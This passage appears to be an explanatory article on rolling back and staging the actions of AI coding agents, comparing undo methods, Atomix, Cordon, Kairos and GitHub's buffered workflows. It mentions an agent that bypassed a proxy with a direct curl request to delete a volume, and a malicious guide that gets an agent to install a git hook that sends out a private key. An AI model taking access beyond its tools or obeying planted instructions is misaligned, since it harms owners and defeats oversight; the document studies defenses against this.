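If the proxy can't compensate for a request, it rejects the request before it reaches the service, so the shop's test email would never go out. This is safe, but it stops the agent from doing what the owner wanted. An owner who needs the email would have to let the agent send it some other way and accept that a rollback can't undo it.

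The agent may also find another way to change the database by itself, as PocketOS's agent did, and the proxy's log wouldn't contain that change. PLANARIAN's sandbox can have network access when a task needs it, so an owner who relies on the undo log should let the sandbox reach the database only through the proxy.

Unlike a restore of the whole database, the proxy's undo keeps any new orders. But PLANARIAN's consistency guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or change, which is often false in a live shop.

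### When somebody else changes the same price

Suppose the agent reduces a product's price from 40 to 30. A colleague of the owner sees the new price on the website, thinks it's too low and sets it to 35 in the shop's own admin page. The owner then rolls back the agent's turn. The proxy has no record of the colleague's change, so it overwrites the 35 with 40.

No error appears, and the colleague may not find out until a customer complains. If the proxy restores whole rows, it would also erase a new product description the colleague had written in the meantime.

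Waghmare and Sufi's conditional update, described in the first section, avoids this by restoring the old price only in rows that still contain the agent's value. PLANARIAN's post-image contains only the keys of the changed rows, so the proxy would also have to save the agent's new values. Another option is to reverse the calculation, as in the airline example. The table compares the three methods for the price and for the flight that had 100 reserved seats.

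| Undo method | Price: 40, changed to 30, then set to 35 by a colleague | Seats: 100, plus 1 to be undone, plus 3 for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Write the old value back | 40, which loses the colleague's change | 100, which loses three bookings |
| Write it back only if nobody has changed it since | 35, which keeps the colleague's change | 104, which keeps a seat nobody wants |
| Reverse the calculation | 45, a price nobody chose | 103, which is correct |

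No single undo method works for both seat counts and prices. Adding and subtracting seats gives the same total in any order, so an airline can remove one booking from the middle without disturbing the others. Setting a price replaces the previous value, so the order matters. A proxy that sees only SQL can't always tell which kind of change a program is making, because the program can also reserve a seat by reading a count of 100 and writing 101.

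For prices, the conditional update is probably the best choice, especially if it also reports the skipped rows to the owner. Even so, 35 may not be the right price. The colleague chose it in response to the agent's 30, and the product would probably still cost 40 if the agent had done nothing, so somebody has to ask the colleague what the price should be.

### Why a refund doesn't erase a purchase

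Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) studied this problem in general in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. If other transactions have read a change and acted on it, a database could undo them too, but this can spread to a very large number of transactions. Compensation instead removes the original change as far as possible and leaves the later transactions in place. Korth and colleagues judge the result by comparing it with a hypothetical history in which only the later transactions ran, though the two don't have to match.

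Their everyday example is a customer who returns an item to a store. The purchase may have caused the store to order a replacement from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. After the return, the store has to decide whether to cancel the supplier's order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a full refund or store credit. The answers depend on the store's policies, so no software could work them out from the record of the sale.

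The same would happen in the shop if somebody bought a 40-dollar product while the agent's price was 30. Restoring the price doesn't affect that order. The owner could cancel it and refund the 30 dollars, but the customer may have bought the product as a birthday present and would have to find another. The owner might also have to pay a card-processing fee. Letting the order stand costs the shop 10 dollars and is probably the better choice. PLANARIAN couldn't make this decision, since the agent didn't place the order and the proxy has no record of it.

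Compensation can also fall short even when it restores the data exactly. Suppose an agent reserves the last seat on a flight at 10:00 and cancels it at 10:05. At 10:02, another traveler sees that the flight is full and books with a different airline. The cancellation makes the seat available again, but the traveler already has a ticket for another flight.

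## Holding actions back until they are safe to release

Of the approaches in the first section, only withholding is left for the shop's test email. Software can withhold an action by *staging* it, which means recording it and holding it back until the task is certain to go ahead. As in BranchFS, a *commit* makes the pending changes final, and an *abort* discards them.

Business software often holds outgoing messages in a "transactional outbox". When a customer places an order, the shop's program saves the order and the confirmation email in one database transaction, and a separate program sends the email afterwards. If the order fails, the database discards both. Holding back a coding agent's actions is harder because nobody knows in advance which tools it will call, and most tools act immediately.

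### Three classes of side effect in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds staging to existing tools. The program sits between the agent and the tools and groups related tool calls into a transaction. In the paper's main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can still cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't take back an email it has already sent.

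Atomix therefore treats a tool call according to its class:

| Class | Examples | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database update, refundable booking | The tool runs immediately | Atomix accepts the change as final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
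| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

The agent gets the tool's real result after a reversible call, but after the other two kinds it gets only an acknowledgment that Atomix has stored or queued the request.

For each tool, Atomix needs an *adapter*, a short piece of code that specifies which class a call belongs to and which data it reads or changes. The adapter also supplies an idempotency key and, where possible, a way to undo the call. The 20 adapters in the prototype average about 17 lines, and the tools don't need to change.

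### When Atomix lets a transaction commit

Before a transaction can commit, the program that coordinates the agents has to *seal* it, which closes its list of reads and side effects. The program seals a transaction only when none of its calls are still running. If a tool reports another side effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without a seal, Atomix might send the confirmation email while the flight booking is still under way.

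Sealing isn't enough if several agents work with the same data. Atomix also waits until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. A sealed transaction T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

The symbols mean the following:

- R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, such as the shop's prices or its mailbox.
- r is any one of those resources.
- e(T) is a number that gives T its place in the order of work. Atomix hands out increasing numbers called *epochs*, and e(T) is the highest epoch among T's reads and side effects.
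- frontier(r) shows how far work on r has progressed. The coordinating program may raise it to a number only when every transaction that uses r and has a lower epoch has committed or aborted.

Suppose agent A asks the database to change a price from 20 to 14, and this request gets epoch 5. The database is slow, so agent B still reads the old price of 20 at epoch 6, and at epoch 7 it asks to send an email quoting that price. B's transaction uses the prices and the mailbox, and its e(T) is 7.

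| Moment | frontier(prices) | frontier(mailbox) | Does B's transaction pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's update is still under way | 5 | 7 | No, because 5 is less than 7 |
| A's transaction has finished | 7 | 7 | Yes |

B doesn't have to wait for itself, because only transactions with an epoch below 7 can hold the frontier back.

The email can pass this test and still be out of date, so Atomix also gives each resource a version number, which goes up whenever a transaction that changes the resource commits. If A's update has committed, B's email quotes the old price. Atomix detects that the version has changed since B read the price, aborts B's transaction and schedules a retry, so B can write a new email with the price of 14. If A's update failed and the price is still 20, the original email can go out.

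Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. In 100 runs with Atomix, no conflicting changes went through, compared with about five per run without any coordination. Locking the whole workflow also prevented the conflicts, but it made each task wait 112 milliseconds on average.

### The shop's test email in Atomix

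In step 5 of the shop's turn, the agent asks the mail service to send a test email. With Atomix, this would work as follows:

1. The adapter classifies the call as irreversible. Atomix stores the recipient and the text, and the mail service receives nothing.
2. The agent gets an acknowledgment that the email is queued. It finishes its work and reports to the owner.
3. The harness seals the transaction. No other agent is working on the shop, so the frontiers don't hold it back.
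4. Atomix runs a final check, if the developer has added one.
5. If the check succeeds, Atomix sends the email. Otherwise, it discards the email and reverses the earlier changes for which it has a compensating action, starting with the most recent.

That final check has to include the owner's approval. The frontier rule checks only for conflicting work, so with a single agent it would release the email almost immediately, before the owner had seen anything.

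The developer also has to put the whole turn into one transaction, although Mohammadi and colleagues recommend smaller ones, usually covering one phase of the agent's work. If the email had its own transaction, Atomix could send it before the owner rejected the discount field.

Atomix wouldn't hold back the price update from step 4, because it treats database updates as reversible. Customers could see the discounted prices while the owner was still deciding. If the owner said no, Atomix would put the old prices back, with the difficulties described in the previous section. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. For a live shop, it would be safer to have the adapter hold price updates too.

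### How well Atomix recovered from faults

The main test used retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests with tools. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks, and every tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. A success counted as clean only if the run left no duplicates, leftovers or failed compensations. Atomix succeeded cleanly in 17 of the 30 tasks. *Checkpoint replay*, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, did so in 16, a statistical tie. The other methods succeeded in 0–7% of tasks.

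Without faults, the agent completed 6 of 10 tasks with Atomix, so the faults only slightly reduced the number it completed. Real tools fail far less often, though, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe the fault rate as a stress setting. They also wrote their own versions of the competing methods instead of testing finished products.

So this test gives little reason to choose Atomix over checkpoint replay, but the email test gives a stronger one. It had 500 runs in which the agent requested an email that should not go out, for example because a later tool call had failed or the agent had based its plan on old data.

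| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Compensating actions (sagas) | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

Every method sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't stop the invalid ones by blocking everything. But two older methods also sent no invalid emails once Mohammadi and colleagues set them up to hold email back, so the result supports staging in general more than it supports Atomix. The argument for Atomix is that it takes less work per tool, about 17 lines of code compared with 30 to 50.

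### Cordon's shadow files and outbox

Atomix mainly checks whether the steps of a transaction succeeded and whether other work conflicts with them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the agent's actions are acceptable when taken together.

In one example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads log files that contain an API key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. A filter that checks one call at a time could easily miss this.

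Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It keeps the agent's local changes in *shadow state*, a private version of the project folder that works much like a BranchFS branch. Before running a shell command, Cordon copies the project to a temporary folder and adds the agent's changes so far. The command runs there in a sandbox, without network access unless the tool needs it. Afterwards, Cordon compares the files and adds any differences to the shadow state.

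Larger projects take longer to copy, so Cordon's sandbox snapshots leave out some folders, including `.git` and `node_modules`. BranchFS avoids most of the copying.

Messages and requests to outside services go into an *outbox*. Each entry records an idempotency key, the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether the agent has permission to send it.

When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all of this together. In the outage example, it can follow the link from the log file to the summary to the Slack message. If the channel isn't allowed to receive secrets, Cordon aborts the transaction. Otherwise, it applies the shadow state to the real folder and releases the approved messages.

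`models.py` and the test data would stay untouched until the commit. The email would wait in the outbox, and so would the price update if the database tool declares it as an outside action. Customers would then see the discount only if the shop's owner accepted the turn.

A crash during the release is harder to handle, because it may be unclear whether a message has gone out. After a restart, messages that were still waiting stay in the outbox. Cordon resends a message it had started sending only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, a person has to investigate. This avoids most duplicates, but an email may stay unsent until someone notices.

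### What Cordon stopped

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each contained a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or changing a sensitive file. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

In one task, a helper command that looked routine secretly added a line to an SSH settings file. Cordon found the change in the shadow state and blocked it. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would have permitted this, but Cordon limits how many files a transaction may delete.

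The perfect score isn't very surprising, since the tasks test the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. It doesn't show how Cordon would handle a risk its designers hadn't thought of, or how often Cordon blocks harmless work. Tests on ordinary tasks suggest that such blocking isn't a big problem. On part of τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without, and on part of Terminal-Bench it was 100% either way.

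A separate test covered rollback of local files after five kinds of failed step, with 15 trials in total. Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15. `git restore` typically left 73 differences behind, and the work could not continue in any trial. `git reset` followed by `git clean` worked in 12 trials but couldn't repair changed file permissions.

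Approvals took up some of the time that Cordon saved. When every risky action was approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 seconds for the plain agent. When every request was denied, it took 23.64 seconds, because the task ended earlier. These waits are very short, and an owner who was away would delay the commit by much longer.

### Putting each action in the right class

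Staging depends on correct classification because an action classified as reversible goes out immediately. When Mohammadi and colleagues misclassified an irreversible action in one series of tests, 17 of 200 leaked. There were 66 conflicts in 200 runs when calls named too little of the data they touched. Naming too much caused no errors, but it makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

The paper leaves adapter developers to deal with these mistakes. It provides tests for some of the ways a description can be too narrow, and mentions an automatic checker as future work.

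Researchers don't agree on how to classify actions by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions with an exact inverse, actions with an acceptable compensation, and actions with no compensation or only a prohibitively expensive one. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes, and calls an action irreversible if the software can't restore the earlier state by itself. A hotel booking with a cancellation fee is reversible at a cost in Atomix and compensable under the first scheme, but irreversible under the second, because canceling it requires the hotel's cooperation. The stricter definition is safer for staging, but it means holding back more actions.

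MCP tools can come with hints that indicate whether a tool only reads data or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi found that these hints often aren't precise enough for classification. They compared the hints for 481 tools with their own draft labels, which have five classes, and the two differed for 118 tools. The hints can't indicate that an action can be compensated for, and the MCP specification warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source.

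The right class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. During review of the draft labels, an AI suggested treating a browser search tool as read-only, but the tool has an option to save its output to a file. Even opening a web page can be irreversible if the agent has put private data into the address, because the site's owner receives the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule that applies once the agent has read something. It treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

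The recorded runs used to test this rule included 29 in which a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The rule would have triggered an approval request for that action in all 29 runs, whereas requesting approval only for calls that change data would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the number of approval requests rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. These figures are projections from recordings, so how users would have responded is unknown.

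The software treats any tool that isn't on the list as irreversible. This is a sensible default for staging because a mistake then causes a delay rather than an unwanted email.

### Calls that bypass the adapter

Atomix can hold only the calls that reach its adapters. If the shop's agent wrote a short script that contacted the mail service directly, as PocketOS's agent did with Railway, the email would go out immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues say Atomix does not cover such calls, and recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible.

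Cordon is stricter because it runs shell commands in a sandbox and rejects tools that can't describe their side effects, or at least records them as violations. But Chen and colleagues also limit their guarantees to actions that Cordon can observe.

GitHub gives the agent no write access at all in Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents automatically on projects hosted there. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read from GitHub but can only add its proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, GitHub checks the proposals. The workflow's author can allow only certain kinds of change and limit their number, for example to three pull requests. A separate job with write access then carries out the proposals that pass. An agent that tried to open an issue with `curl` would fail because it has no login that allows it to write.

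This works well for GitHub because all the changes go to one service, which also runs the agent. The shop's owner uses a database from one company and a mail service from another, so somebody would have to build a similar buffer for each.

Another option is to hold requests as they leave the agent's virtual machine. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor there that stages changes to the project's files and passes all network traffic through a proxy. The monitor treats emails from a mail tool and from a script alike, because both reach it as network requests. It decides most cases using a set of rules. For the rest, it holds the action and asks a person or a second language model.

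While an action is held, more evidence may appear about whether it is safe to release. In the paper's example, a malicious guide tells an agent to install a script that Git runs before every commit. Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor lets the agent continue with a staged copy. When the agent makes a commit, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the request and discards the script.

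Kairos would have intercepted PocketOS's `curl` request, but might have released it if the second model had classified deleting the volume as part of the task. Because Kairos works at the edge of the machine, it has access only to a request and its contents, whereas an adapter can identify which tool the agent used and what each argument means. The security tests used simulated tools rather than real network traffic, so they tested the monitor's decisions more than its ability to catch every request.

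### Working without the real result

An agent can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened yet. With Atomix or Cordon, the shop's agent would learn only that its test email is in a queue. If the password for the mail service were wrong, nobody would find out until after the owner accepts the turn.

Hempel and colleagues divide network requests by whether the agent needs the real answer. If a request only reports success, Kairos can hold it and give the agent a stand-in answer. If the agent needs real content, as when it opens a web page, Kairos has to decide whether to send the request before the agent can continue. In practice, Kairos treats requests that fetch something as needing a real answer and requests that change something as not needing one. The shop's test email doesn't fit this rule, because sending it changes something but the agent still needs the real result.

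The stand-ins also made tasks less likely to succeed. On open-ended tasks with hidden malicious instructions, those that continued past one held action succeeded 90% as often as usual, and those that continued past two or more succeeded 62% as often. Later steps often depended on something that hadn't happened, so the effects of delaying actions can add up quickly in a long turn.

Refusing every doubtful action instead of holding it back would make the agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through hidden instructions, the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos, but only 42.7% when the monitor refused everything that its rules didn't clearly allow. Successful attacks were about equally rare either way.

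When Kairos refuses a held action, it can't remove the stand-in answer from the agent's conversation. Instead, it sends the agent a notice that the action didn't take place, similar to PLANARIAN's notice after a rollback.

Sometimes a placeholder can stand in for the result of an action that is being held back. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), an agent that proposes a new issue can give it a temporary identifier and use that identifier in later proposals, such as a comment that refers to the issue. GitHub replaces the identifier with the real number when it creates the issue. This works because the agent needs only a name for the issue. The shop's agent can't use a placeholder to find out whether an email will arrive.

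The owner could make an exception for that email. The harness could show it to the owner as soon as the agent tries to send it, then send it and give the agent the real answer. The owner would have to be available mid-turn. A rollback couldn't unsend the email, but that hardly matters if it goes to the owner's own address.

### Approving the wrong action

Staging gives somebody a chance to stop a mistake, but doesn't ensure that they notice it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 22 transactions that worked technically but broke a rule about what the agent was supposed to do. Atomix committed all 22. After they added a final check for that rule, it committed none. They deliberately leave such checks to the developer, who has to know in advance what to check for.

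Cordon has more built-in rules, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that it can recognize every wrong action either. If the shop's email offered 30% off when the owner meant 3%, it would still contain no secret and go to a permitted address, so only someone who knew the intended discount would catch the error.

GitHub also acknowledges that an agent can stay within its limits and still write something plausible but inappropriate. It recommends monitoring and regular reviews, and has a preview mode that shows proposed changes without making them. People are less likely to read a preview carefully if it contains 40 changes.

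The situation can also change between approval and release. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying each approval to one version of the plan, the current state of the data and a single use. The software then stages the action, collects the resulting changes and compares them with what the user approved. This could catch a price update that affects the whole shop when the owner approved it for only one product.

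But not every change should cancel an approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a data snapshot because the snapshot has passed validation. The snapshot's version number goes up if somebody adds an audit note or if the snapshot later fails validation, but only the failure makes publishing unsafe. A version check like the one in Atomix would stop the agent from publishing in either case. Checking whether the snapshot is still valid would stop it only after the failure, but somebody has to specify which facts matter for each kind of action.

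Even correct approvals don't ensure that held actions all go out together. Suppose the owner approves an email to customers and a post on the shop's social media page. Atomix sends the email, but the social media service rejects the post. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went out and which failed. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software like Atomix can't prevent this on its own. Both services would have to support a joint commit, in which each guarantees that it can carry out its part before either one acts, and ordinary mail services don't offer that.
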